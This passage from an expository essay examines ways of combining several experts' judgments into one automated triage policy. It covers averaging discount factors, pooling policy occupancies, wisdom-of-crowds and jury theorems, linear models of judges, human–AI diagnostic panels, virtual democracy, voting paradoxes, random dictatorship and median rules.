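| 0.7 | 48 − 98 + 49 = −1 |

Both planners want the change, but the machine rejects it. The impatient planner cares mostly about the immediate gain, and the patient one gives almost full weight to the later gain. The change is worthwhile only at discount factors below 0.6 or above 0.8, which do not form a convex set.

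Jackson and Yariv (2011) prove in *Collective Dynamic Choice* that no other formula escapes both problems. They assume that each member has a constant discount factor and that all members evaluate the same stream of benefits. The group must rank all streams with a smooth utility function that respects unanimity. Its ranking of two streams must also stay the same if both start one period later, after an identical first period, or if a part they share changes. Under these conditions, the group's discount factor must equal one member's. If no two members have the same discount factor, the group must adopt that member's preferences entirely.

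The theorem applies only to streams with benefits in several periods. With only two periods, or when every option is one benefit at one date, a constant average discount factor never overrules a unanimous group. Voting does not solve the general problem either. Jackson and Yariv show that majority cycles arise unless most members have the same discount factor or the choice of streams is severely limited, so the member with the median discount factor does not generally decide the outcome.

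Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, object that the theorem requires more than consistency over time. A consistent group carries out today's plan tomorrow. Jackson and Yariv also assume, without stating it, that the group applies the same ranking afresh at every date. If the group drops this assumption, it can stay consistent by changing its members' weights as time passes:

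$$w_i(t)=\frac{w_i\,\delta_i^{\,t}}{\sum_j w_j\,\delta_j^{\,t}},$$

where $w_i$ is member $i$'s weight at the start and $\delta_i$ is the member's discount factor. In the example, the weights after one period are 0.36 for the impatient planner and 0.64 for the patient one. Waiting for the 13.5 is then worth 10.2, so the machine keeps to its plan. After ten periods, the patient planner has 99.7 percent of the weight. This looks like a dictatorship, but it only carries out a plan in which the impatient planner chose to have more influence early on.

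Millner and Heal defend these shifting weights with a story about twins, Ada and Bertha, who share an inheritance equally. Ada spends most of hers within ten years while Bertha saves. A planner who started afresh would give some of Bertha's savings to Ada, which seems unfair. But Millner and Heal think starting afresh is a more realistic description of successive generations sharing an oil field, because the people who made the first plan are no longer there to insist on it. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) adds a moral reason for starting afresh, which is that a generation should not be stuck with its ancestors' preferences.

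Jackson and Yariv also ran an experiment in which participants chose streams of payments for groups whose members had different discount factors. Three quarters of the participants showed present bias, and fewer than 2 percent were consistent by the theorem's standard. Millner and Heal reply that the participants never revisited a plan after its first period, so the experiment could not show whether they would have reversed it.

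For a triage machine, the objection succeeds if the same panel is responsible throughout an emergency. The designer can then count the periods from the first casualty and keep the original weights of 1, 0.7 and 0.53. A machine that restarts the count with each decision will keep abandoning its plans, so averaging the experts' patience also requires a memory, at least of when the plan began.

### Pooling whole policies

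Averaging is safer when it combines whole courses of action. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) describes a policy by its state-action occupancy, the share of time it spends taking each action in each situation. Suppose the two medics get a new pair of patients every two turns, and each situation's description includes who has already had a turn.

| Situation | Who gets the turn | Medic A | Medic B | Average |
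|---|---|---|---|---|
| No turns yet | Patient 1 | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| No turns yet | Patient 2 | 0% | 50% | 25% |
| Patient 1 has had a turn | Patient 1 | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| Patient 2 has had a turn | Patient 2 | 0% | 50% | 25% |

To turn an occupancy $d$ back into a policy, one divides the time spent on each action $a$ in a situation $s$ by the total time spent in that situation:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{d(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}d(s,a')}.$$

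The averaged policy picks either patient for the first turn and then always continues with the same one. Averaging the medics' action probabilities in each situation would give a worse result. Medic B always treats Patient 2, so that choice would get half the weight even after Patient 1 has had a turn, which never happens under Medic B. The machine would then switch patients half the time, even though it could see which patient had already had a turn.

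The possible occupancies form a convex set, so the average of several is always the occupancy of some policy. Because a member's expected reward is linear in the occupancy, that policy gives each member the average of what she would expect to get from the members' own policies. In the example of the fallen tree, neither driver ever hits it, so the policy with their average occupancy never does either.

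This depends on a full description of the situation. If the description leaves out who has had a turn, the copy without memory still gives each patient half the turns, so its occupancy matches the medics' records, but half the time nobody survives.

An averaged occupancy can also be worse than a compromise. If each of two members gets a reward of 1 from her own policy and 0 from the other's, the average gives each of them 0.5, but another policy might give both of them 0.6. Alamdari and colleagues therefore search the whole set of occupancies. Adding up rewards would bring back the problem of scale that affects averaged weights, so they instead define a member's score for a policy as the share of the set, by volume, that she likes no better. Several voting rules then carry over:

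| Rule | Policy it selects | Difficulty of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | The one that is the best possible for the most members | Hard even to approximate in the worst case |
| Approval | The one that the most members score above a cut-off, such as 0.9 | Hard in the worst case for cut-offs above 7/8 |
| Borda count | The one with the highest total score | Unknown |
| Proportional veto | One that remains acceptable when any 30 percent of members can veto 30 percent of policies, and likewise for other shares | Efficient |
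| Quantile fairness | The one whose lowest score from any member is highest | Efficient |

Standard optimization software can handle the first three rules in practice, at least approximately. For quantile fairness, Alamdari and colleagues prove that some policy always gets a score of at least $1/e$, or about 37 percent, from every member. The guarantee is modest, since a member may still prefer most other policies. Breaking ties by total reward can prevent unanimity violations under each rule.

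The team tested the rules in a simulation where an inspector can visit only one of five warehouses at a time and each of five members cares about a different warehouse. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone does equally well. Maximizing total reward gave an index of 0.44 and almost ignored one member, while quantile fairness and the Borda count both gave about 0.02. The comparison favours these two rules because the simulation put the members' rewards on different scales and the total added them without adjustment.

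The framework also leaves out two of the hardest disagreements. It assumes that all members agree on what each action is likely to lead to, which excludes the two doctors who disagreed about internal bleeding. It also gives everyone the same discount factor, so it can't represent the patient and impatient planners.

Measuring policies by volume is also a problem because the volumes depend on how the designer lists the actions. Suppose one medic always wants to evacuate and another always wants to operate. If the designer lists one action for each, the policy chosen under quantile fairness evacuates half the time. If the designer lists two equivalent ways to operate, a larger share of the possible policies mostly operate, and the chosen policy evacuates only about 29 percent of the time. The medics' preferences are the same in both cases, so a designer should merge equivalent actions before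 pooling.

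## When a crowd's average beats its members

Pooling can break up plans and merge different people's values. But when experts estimate a fact, their average can be more accurate than any of their individual estimates, and it shouldn't be rejected just because none of them proposed it.

### Averaging estimates of a fact

In 1907, the statistician Francis Galton described a contest in which visitors to a livestock show in Plymouth guessed what an ox would weigh once slaughtered and dressed. He reported that the 787 legible entries had a median of 1,207 pounds and that the ox weighed 1,198. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, checked Galton's papers and found that the median was actually 1,208 pounds and the ox weighed 1,197. The mean guess was also 1,197 pounds, while half of the competitors missed by 35 pounds or more.

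A good median proves less than it seems to. If the true weight is above the median, everyone who guessed below the median did worse than it did, so, as *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) points out, a median automatically beats about half the crowd. The mean has a guarantee of its own. For any estimates $x_1,\dots,x_n$ with mean $\bar x$ and any true value $t$,

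$$(\bar x-t)^2=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-t)^2-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar x)^2.$$

The average's squared error equals the members' mean squared error minus the variance of their estimates. Suppose one medic expects 8 casualties, another expects 14, and 10 arrive. Their squared errors are 4 and 16, with a mean of 10. Each estimate is 3 away from the average of 11, so the variance is 9, and the average's squared error is $10-9=1$. The average is closer to the truth than either estimate, even though neither medic said 11.

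The identity is algebraic, so it holds even for crowds that guess badly. It guarantees only that the average's squared error is no larger than the members' mean squared error. If 8 casualties had arrived, the first medic would have been exactly right and the average would have been off by 3. If 20 had arrived, the average would have been 9 short and the second medic only 6 short. For the average to beat every member, the errors must fall on both sides of the truth and roughly balance. *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) gives this as the usual explanation for accurate crowds.

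For yes-or-no questions, the Marquis de Condorcet proved a similar result in 1785, now known as the jury theorem. Suppose three medics each have a 70 percent chance of being right about whether a casualty is bleeding internally, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.7^3+3\times0.7^2\times0.3=0.343+0.441=0.784.$$

With 25 such medics the figure is about 98 percent, and it approaches 100 percent as the group grows. But voting amplifies whichever way the members lean, so if each medic has only a 40 percent chance of being right, the majority in a group of three is right 35 percent of the time, and in a group of 25 only about 15 percent.

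### Composite judges and models of judges

Medics with decision styles are more like clinicians weighing several pieces of information about a patient than like people guessing a weight. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) analysed the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists on 861 psychiatric patients. For each patient, the psychologists saw 11 scores from a personality questionnaire and rated how likely the patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. Goldberg fitted a linear rule to each psychologist's ratings, without using the patients' real diagnoses. He also averaged all 29 sets of ratings into a "composite judge". The table shows how strongly each set of ratings correlated with the diagnoses, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

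| Source of the ratings | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Least accurate psychologist | 0.14 |
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Typical model of a psychologist | 0.31 |
| Model of the composite judge | 0.33 |
| Composite judge | 0.35 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Most accurate model of a psychologist | 0.43 |
| Linear rule fitted to the diagnoses themselves | 0.46 |

Only four of the 29 psychologists did better than the composite. The most accurate psychologist differed from one hospital to the next, and Goldberg found no reliable way to identify the best one without knowing the diagnoses. Twenty-five of the models were more accurate than the psychologists they copied.

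A formula that Goldberg took from earlier work explains both results. A judge's accuracy is

$$r=G\,R_e\,R_s+C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}.$$

Here $R_e$ is the accuracy of the best linear rule, $G$ is how well the judge's own linear rule agrees with it, $R_s$ is how consistently the judge follows their own rule, and $C$ measures valid insight that no linear rule captures. A model of the judge applies the judge's rule with perfect consistency, so its accuracy is $G\,R_e$. The model loses the insight that $C$ measures, but for most of the psychologists the gain from consistency was larger than this loss.

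Averaging the psychologists raised $R_s$ from 0.77 to 0.89, because one person's lapse on a given patient rarely coincided with another's. It raised $G$ only from 0.68 to 0.72. More than half of the composite's advantage over the typical psychologist therefore came from greater consistency, and rather little from a better underlying policy. The composite also kept some of the psychologists' nonlinear insight, which is probably why a linear model of it did slightly worse.

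In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) asked whether such models succeed because they capture an expert's wisdom. He and his colleague Corrigan put the variables on a common scale and chose the weights at random, except for their signs, which they set correctly so that better test scores, for example, always counted in an applicant's favour. The table compares the average accuracy of these random rules with that of the judges, their models and a rule with equal weights.

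| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings, judged by an admissions committee | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

The last row comes from Dawes's own study of 111 graduate students, though the committee's figure is based on only 23 of them. Random weights did about as well as the models of the judges or better, so the models' accuracy depended little on the experts' exact priorities. Equal weights did better still. The equal-weight rule is the average of the random rules, and an average of rules that each have some validity predicts better than those rules do on average, which supports pooling.

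The experts' knowledge of which features mattered, and in which direction, was still essential. Dawes describes doctors who recorded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated overall severity. Their ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a statistical model could predict survival from the features the doctors had recorded.

Later evidence largely supports this. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, combined 35 studies and found that models of judges were more accurate than the judges themselves. The advantage did not clearly depend on the field or the judges' expertise, but it was larger when the standard was an objective outcome than when it was a test score or someone's opinion. In one study, which used the judgment of an expert on the guidelines as the standard, models of 40 general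 practitioners did slightly worse than the doctors themselves at deciding whether to prescribe an antidepressant. Triage decisions often resemble this case, because a panel's opinion may be the only standard available.

### Pooled diagnosis

Pooling can combine diagnoses from physicians and language models. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, used 2,133 written cases for which physicians had supplied 40,762 ranked lists of possible diagnoses, and asked five language models for similar lists. They gave a diagnosis one point for first place on a list, half a point for second, a third of a point for third and so on, and gave more weight to more accurate sources.

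The five models combined outperformed 85 percent of the physicians, but groups that mixed physicians and models did better than groups of either kind alone. Even the weakest model, which was less accurate than the average physician, usually improved a group of physicians slightly. Depending on the model, its list omitted the correct diagnosis in 34 to 54 percent of cases, and a single physician listed it in about a third of those cases. The models date from around 2024 and newer ones are far stronger, so a physician may now add less. But a weaker member can still improve a group if it makes different mistakes.

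Giving doctors access to a model differs from pooling their judgments with its output, because a doctor can ignore the model's answer but an aggregation rule has to count it. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without a language model. Those with the model scored 76 percent and those without it 74 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

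### Chess models that outplay the people they copy

A single model trained on many people's choices can also outperform all of them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained one model to predict the next move using only online chess games between players rated up to 1000, and another using only games between players rated up to 1300. Both reached a rating of about 1500, although their training did not reward winning.

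This worked only at a low temperature, a setting that controls how a model turns probabilities into moves. At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move as often as it predicts people would. Near 0, it almost always plays the most likely move. Suppose that in some position every player finds the good move 40 percent of the time and otherwise picks one of six blunders, each 10 percent of the time. A model that predicts these players accurately would blunder 60 percent of the time at a temperature of 1 and almost never near 0.

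Zhang and colleagues prove that a model that reproduces the full spread of experts' moves cannot beat the best player it learned from, if every player is equally represented in each position. Its expected result is the average of the players' results, which cannot exceed the highest of them. Such a model therefore misses the benefit of pooling the experts' decisions. Choosing the most common move instead amounts to a vote. Zhang and colleagues found that this raised the chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, with the largest gains, some above five points, in a small number of positions.

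The errors also have to vary. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not outperform those players. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles an erratic player rated 1500, but a player rated 1500 does not resemble an erratic player rated 2000. Consistent with this, moves in common positions varied less in this model's training data than in the other two sets.

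In a follow-up paper, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on paragraphs that simulated experts wrote about a fictional world. When 100 experts each knew only 20 percent of the facts and made independent mistakes about the rest, the model answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly. The right answer can be the most common one even when few experts give it, as long as the wrong answers are scattered. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that real people who don't know a subject often share the same misconceptions, which would defeat this method.

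They describe two other ways for a model to surpass its sources. One is for people to supply more data on subjects they know well. If a burns surgeon makes most of the burn decisions in a hospital's log, a model trained on the log will learn about burns mainly from her. This fails if whoever works the most shifts dominates the log. The second way is to combine different people's knowledge. A model might learn from one expert where a person works and from another where that employer is based, and then answer a question that neither expert could.

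*CHSM8* (2026) did the opposite, taking a chess model trained on many people's games and training it further on those of 14 individual top players, past and present. This changed its accuracy in predicting a player's moves by between −0.5 and +3.2 percentage points and kept its strength within 40 rating points of the original. Perhaps strong players mostly choose the same moves, so the pooled model already predicted most of them. The extra training may also have failed to capture the players' styles.

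### When everyone makes the same mistake

Dietrich and List extend Condorcet's theorem to medians of numerical estimates. Their Theorem 4 assumes that members are equally reliable, that their errors are independent, and that each member has a less than 50% chance of overestimating and a less than 50% chance of underestimating. As the group grows, the probability that the median is exactly right then rises toward certainty. Because true values are consistent with one another, the inconsistencies that medians can produce also disappear in the limit.

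Equal reliability matters least, because members only need to be competent on average. Independence is harder to secure. Medics who never speak to each other may still have read the same scan or learned from the same textbook. Suppose a monitor misleads everyone in one case out of ten. Each medic is right 80 percent of the time when the monitor works and 20 percent when it misleads, or 74 percent overall. If their errors were independent, a large group would almost always be right. Because they share a monitor, the group will be right in nearly all the cases where the monitor works and wrong in nearly all the cases where it misleads, however many medics join.

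Treating the faulty monitor as a known circumstance makes the medics' remaining errors independent, but the medics are then no longer competent in every circumstance, because they are usually wrong when the monitor misleads. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls this the fundamental tension between independence and competence. Dietrich and List's weaker Theorem 5 requires only that good circumstances be at least as likely as equally bad ones. Larger groups still do better under this assumption, but their accuracy usually levels off short of certainty.

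A formula in *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of AI systems that vote on answers to mathematics problems, shows how much correlation costs. If the errors of $N$ voters have an average correlation of $\rho$, they are worth only

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent voters. With a correlation of 0.3, eight voters are worth 2.6, and even an unlimited number are worth only 3.3. Telling copies of one model to use different strategies sounds like a remedy, but the study found that it did not work.

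Adding different models doesn't always help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of multiple-choice questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but those that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. Choosing members for variety can reduce the problem. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), groups selected for diversity gave fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable groups on all ten benchmarks, though at most 4.3 fewer per 100 questions.

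Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, tested whether discussion improves on averaging. Three small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google first answered alone, then exchanged short messages for up to ten rounds to reach a consensus. The tasks included estimating the number of disks in a jar, judging scientific papers and forecasting World Cup matches. The consensus was more accurate than the average of the models' first answers. In the jar task, for example, the mean squared error on a logarithmic scale fell from 0.195 to 0.164.

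Groups of three copies of one model showed no measurable gain from talking, on either the jars or the papers. A panel of medics who all trained at the same hospital may have a milder version of this problem. The mixed group was less accurate than the best single model on three of the study's four tasks. But Google's model was best on jars and football and Anthropic's was best on papers, so the mixed group was still a sensible choice for anyone who could not tell in advance which model to trust.

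### Whether the argument extends to values

The ox's weight, the psychiatric patients' diagnoses and the results of the chess games each provided a standard for judging success, but triage values may have no such standard. Suppose one medic would accept at most an 8 percent risk to a helicopter crew and another would accept at most 14 percent. Their average of 11 percent can be more accurate than their own figures only if a correct figure exists, because the error identity is defined in terms of distance from a true value $t$.

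The average still has the advantage of the smallest mean squared distance from the members' own figures. This is a reason to consider it fair, not accurate, and it applies only if each side benefits from a result close to what it wanted, which the two drivers steering around the fallen tree did not.

Disagreement about facts may also give people more reason to change their minds than disagreement about values. A medic who expects 8 casualties and learns that an equally good colleague expects 14 has evidence that her estimate is too low, so she may come to endorse the average. If she learns that he would accept more risk to the crew, she has learned something about him but perhaps nothing about how much risk is right. A moral realist could reply that the colleague's considered view is evidence too. But Condorcet's theorem helps only if the members are more often right than wrong, and there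 is no agreed way to check this for values. If they are more often wrong, adding members makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

One of Dawes's examples shows that averaging can work without anyone claiming to know the correct values. In the 1970s, Denver's police wanted a new bullet that would stop attackers more reliably, but critics feared it would cause worse injuries. The researchers Hammond and Adelman asked ballistics experts to rate the available bullets on stopping power, risk of serious injury and danger to bystanders. The policymakers could not agree on how to weight the three, so Hammond and Adelman suggested equal weights. The bullet chosen this way was better than the old one on all three counts, and everyone involved accepted it. Nobody had to believe equal weights were correct, because any positive weights would have favoured the new bullet over the old one.

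A stronger defense of averaging is that people's value judgments contain errors even if their values do not. Goldberg observes that boredom, tiredness or illness sometimes make clinicians judge the same case differently on different occasions. A medic who gives priority to her own unit only when she is exhausted is not expressing a value that a machine should copy. Averaging across medics reduces this kind of noise, as it did for the 29 psychologists.

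Averaging across people removes real differences between them as well as random error. A single round of answers cannot distinguish the two, but retesting can. For example, two medics could state the highest risk to a crew that they would accept, then answer again some months later.

| | First answer | Second answer | Medic's own average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable disagreement: Medic A | 9% | 11% | 10% |
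| Stable disagreement: Medic B | 19% | 21% | 20% |
| Mostly noise: Medic A | 9% | 21% | 15% |
| Mostly noise: Medic B | 19% | 11% | 15% |

Both scenarios have the same first answers and the same overall average of 15 percent. If the disagreement is stable, 15 percent is neither medic's view, but if it is mostly noise, 15 percent is the best available estimate of what both of them think. A real test would need many more answers, and new cases that closely resemble the old ones, because medics may remember what they said before. Researchers would also need to ask medics about changed answers, since some will have changed their minds for good reasons.

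A biased medic can give the same answer every time, so retesting does not detect bias. A designer could look for bias by changing a detail that the medic says is irrelevant, such as a patient's accent. If her decision changes and this embarrasses her, the machine should not copy the change. If she defends the difference, as she might if the patient belongs to her own unit, it is probably part of her decision style. Averaging removes biases only when they point in different directions, so a prejudice shared by the whole panel will remain.

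A designer can also remove noise without mixing different medics' values, by averaging each medic's repeated answers or fitting a consistent rule to her decisions, as Goldberg did. The designer can then decide whether to combine her judgments with anyone else's.

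## Ways to combine people without averaging them

A designer who has a reliable model of each medic can keep the models separate and have the machine either combine only their decisions or follow one model. This avoids the kind of average that steered a car into a tree, but the resulting policy may still be one that no medic holds.

### A vote among models

In virtual democracy, a designer learns a model of each person's preferences, and the models vote on every new case on those people's behalf. Peters (2024), in *Proportional Representation for Artificial Intelligence*, thinks this is most useful for groups facing too many decisions to vote in person. The medics' weights don't need a common scale, because multiplying all of one medic's weights by ten does not change her model's vote. The models also vote on the decision itself, so the three medics' models would keep the helicopter casualty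 on the ground.

An early version served a charity that transports donated food. In *WeBuildAI* (2019), people involved in the service built models of their own views, and a Borda count among the models decided where donations should go. The participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs, and taking part made the process fairer. Their confidence is weaker evidence than accurate predictions would be, since people may not notice where a model of them is wrong.

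Newer systems use language models. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes "digital twins" trained on volunteers' choices between pairs of policy proposals. The twins captured differences that party loyalties alone would have missed. Adding them to a random sample of citizens gave a better estimate of the population's preferences than the sample alone. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) describes a method for voting on behalf of absent members, which infers each person's weights from the options she approved in the past.

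The main drawback is that some predictions will be wrong, and the voting rule affects how much this matters. *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (Kahng, Lee and colleagues, 2019) proves that the Borda count is robust to prediction errors, while rules that must follow every pairwise majority are not. An option's Borda score adds up its comparisons with all the other options, so errors partly cancel, whereas a few errors can reverse the majority between two options with nearly equal support.

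Errors in the same direction do not cancel. Suppose 60 people in 100 support a proposal. A model that predicts "yes" for everyone is right 60 percent of the time and turns a 60–40 split into 100–0. A model that is equally accurate but makes its errors at random predicts, on average, only 52 votes in favour. *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in four online consultations with over 90,000 participants. Models that predicted individual votes about equally well differed substantially in how well they preserved the overall pattern of opinion.

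If the models are accurate, a vote between two options never overrules a unanimous panel on a single case, but votes on several cases can add up to a result that the whole panel opposes. Suppose three medics vote on whether to evacuate each of three casualties. Each medic mildly favours evacuating two of them and strongly opposes evacuating the other, and each opposes a different one. Every flight passes by two votes to one. If a medic counts +1 for each flight she favours and −3 for the one she opposes, the three flights together are worth −1 to her. All three medics would rather fly nobody, but a yes-or-no vote does not record how strongly they object.

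### When most members lose most votes

Case-by-case voting can also leave a majority dissatisfied when everyone cares equally about every case. *The Price of Majority Support* (2022) credits this paradox to the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. The table adapts an example from *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025) to five medics and three casualties.

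| | Casualty 1 | Casualty 2 | Casualty 3 | Votes the medic loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medic A | Evacuate | Keep | Keep | 2 |
| Medic B | Keep | Evacuate | Keep | 2 |
| Medic C | Keep | Keep | Evacuate | 2 |
| Medic D | Evacuate | Evacuate | Evacuate | 0 |
| Medic E | Evacuate | Evacuate | Evacuate | 0 |
| Majority | Evacuate (3–2) | Evacuate (3–2) | Evacuate (3–2) | |

Every evacuation passes by three votes to two, yet Medics A, B and C are each outvoted on two of the three decisions. Suppose the team instead votes on whole plans, and each medic supports any plan that matches at least two of her three choices. The plan to evacuate everyone fails by three votes to two, and the plan to evacuate nobody passes by the same margin.

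The case-by-case result still matches more individual judgments than evacuating nobody does, 9 out of 15 compared with 6. But six of the nine belong to Medics D and E, who both fully support the result. Their support means that it does not lack support in any of the four senses, even though most of the team would vote against it.

Evacuating only Casualties 1 and 2 would match four of the five medics on two of their three choices each. Medic C would be overruled on all three, and Casualty 3 would be left behind to even out how often the medics got their way, although most of them would have evacuated him.

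The paradox cannot occur if the winning side gets at least three quarters of the votes on average. It requires more than half of the members to lose more than half of the decisions, which would put more than a quarter of all votes on the losing side. According to *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (2023), the paradox also cannot occur if every pair of members disagrees on less than about 41 percent of the issues. Nor can it occur if the members all rank the casualties in the same order of urgency and differ only in where they set the cutoff.

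### Drawing one person at random

The machine can pick one medic's model at random for each case and follow its recommendation instead of counting votes, a method economists call random dictatorship. Every decision is then some medic's first choice, and when all the medics agree on a single case, the machine always does what they chose.

A random draw can also preserve a balance that voting destroys. The three medics, who each rationed blood for a different kind of wound, emptied their store by voting case by case. A random draw would give blood freely only two thirds of the time for each kind of wound. If the three kinds are equally common and need similar amounts of blood, the draw would use about as much on average as any one medic would.

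The medics also have no reason to exaggerate. A medic's report matters only when the machine draws her model, and a false report would then give her a decision she likes less.

Drawing a medic at random for each casualty can mean that similar patients are treated differently for no medical reason. If seven medics in ten would evacuate a certain kind of casualty, two such casualties have a $2\times0.7\times0.3$, or 42 percent, chance of receiving different treatment. Like averaging whole policies, random drawing can also leave every medic worse off than a compromise would.

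Feffer and colleagues cite economists who found the method "unattractive" because it leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone except the person drawn. They also cite the objection that people may trust a colleague's preferences more than those of a random member of the public. A designer can largely answer that objection by drawing only from qualified medics.

A designer could also draw one medic at the start of an emergency and have the machine follow that medic throughout. Patients with the same injury in that emergency would then get the same treatment, and the machine would finish the treatments it started. But an unlucky draw could make the machine follow an extreme medic for every casualty.

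### Proportional shares from anonymous comparisons

To draw fairly, a designer needs to know what each person would choose, and anonymous comparisons do not always show this. Suppose half of one group ranks three treatments A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. In a second group, half rank them B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B. Every pair of treatments splits evenly in both groups, so the comparisons are identical, but A is the favourite of half the people in the first group and of nobody in the second.

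Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, therefore aim for approximate proportionality. The share of people who put a treatment first cannot exceed the share who prefer it to its strongest rival. Their method calculates this upper limit for each treatment and assigns the treatment a probability proportional to its limit.

For the five medics who chose between operating, stabilizing and pain relief, the limits are 60, 40 and 0 percent. The method therefore selects operating 60 percent of the time and stabilizing 40 percent of the time, the same split as a random draw. A Borda count would always select stabilizing, and a maximal lottery would always select operating. When every pair of three treatments splits evenly, the method selects each treatment one third of the time, even if half the group puts one of them first. That treatment then gets only two thirds of its fair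 share, which is one half.

Kim and colleagues tested this on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. With a standard reward-model method, people preferred the recommended film to one picked at random 78 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for the proportional method. But the standard method never recommended some people's favourites. The proportional method recommended every film at least 49 percent as often as people ranked it first.

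The results were less clear for a small language model with simulated evaluators. When the evaluators wanted different styles of answer, the worst-served group got 50 percent of its fair share, compared with 38 percent under a common training method, and the answers were almost as popular. When the evaluators differed in expertise, the figures were only 14 and 13 percent.

### Adopting the most typical member

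A designer who wants a consistent policy but doesn't want to pick a medic at random can adopt the policy of the medic whose judgments are closest to everyone else's. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) describes this as a distance-based rule restricted to the members' own sets of judgments. *Graph Aggregation* (2016) distinguishes it from an ordinary dictatorship, in which the same person decides whatever the others think. Under this rule, the others' views help determine whose policy the machine adopts.

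Choosing one medic's policy rules out all four ways of having no supporter, provided she is consistent, because she would make every one of its decisions herself. But it fits the group somewhat worse. In the election where three voters each picked a Republican for a different office, the three winning Democrats differed from the ballots on three choices in total, while any one voter's ballot differed from the other two on four.

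The fit can never be much worse than that. Suppose a compromise disagrees with member $i$ on $d_i$ questions. Members $i$ and $j$ then disagree with each other on at most $d_i+d_j$ questions. Adding this up over all pairs of the $n$ members shows that the average member's total disagreement with the others is at most

$$\frac{2(n-1)}{n}\sum_i d_i.$$

The most typical member does at least as well as the average member, so her total is always less than twice that of the best compromise. With three members, her total is at most four thirds that of the best compromise, and the election example reaches this limit.

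A policy can fit the group well overall and still go against most members on most decisions. In the table of five medics, D and E are the most typical, with six disagreements each, while A, B and C have eight each. A machine that copied either D or E would evacuate all three casualties, and A, B and C would still disagree with most of its decisions.

The most typical member may not resemble anyone else. Suppose two medics would accept a 2 percent risk to a helicopter crew, two would accept 18 percent, and one would accept 10 percent. The medic in the middle is closest to the group overall, so the machine uses her 10 percent limit, which the other four reject. It also copies her lapses, unless the designer first removes them by fitting a consistent rule to her decisions.

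### Taking the median of each setting

Taking the median also avoids averaging. If a rule has only one setting and the number of medics is odd, the median is a real medic's setting, and the machine uses her policy. A medic who wants a setting above the median cannot raise the median by exaggerating.

When a policy has several settings, the median for each may come from a different person. For example, if each medic evacuates a casualty only when the scores for need, fitness to fly and landing-site safety all reach that medic's minimums, the median minimum for need may come from one medic and the median minimum for fitness to fly from another.

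| | Minimum need | Minimum fitness | Minimum site safety | Casualty who scores 0.6 on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medic A | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | Keep |
| Medic B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | Keep |
| Medic C | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | Keep |
| Median | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | Evacuate |

Taking the median of each minimum gives the same result as the vote on reasons, where the medics vote on each condition, because a score reaches the median minimum exactly when a majority of them think it is high enough. With an odd number of medics and two minimums, medians therefore cannot overrule everyone, though averages can. With three minimums, medians can also overrule everyone.

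Taking the median of each weight can also discard everyone's priorities. If three medics each give all their weight to a different attribute, the median weight is zero for every attribute, and the machine scores all patients equally.

Feffer and colleagues discuss an alternative, the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to everyone's settings. In this example it gives each attribute a weight of one third. It always lies within the region that the members' settings span, so it keeps any unanimous decision that meets the convexity condition. But a member can sometimes gain by misreporting her settings. No single member can gain this way when the designer takes the median of each setting separately.

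### Giving minorities a share of the decisions

A team that makes many decisions can let different members prevail at different times. Phragmén's rule, devised in 1894 for parliamentary elections, does this by tracking who has already got their way. It works as if every medic received the same steady income of voting money. Each decision costs 1 unit, and the option whose supporters can first raise that amount wins.

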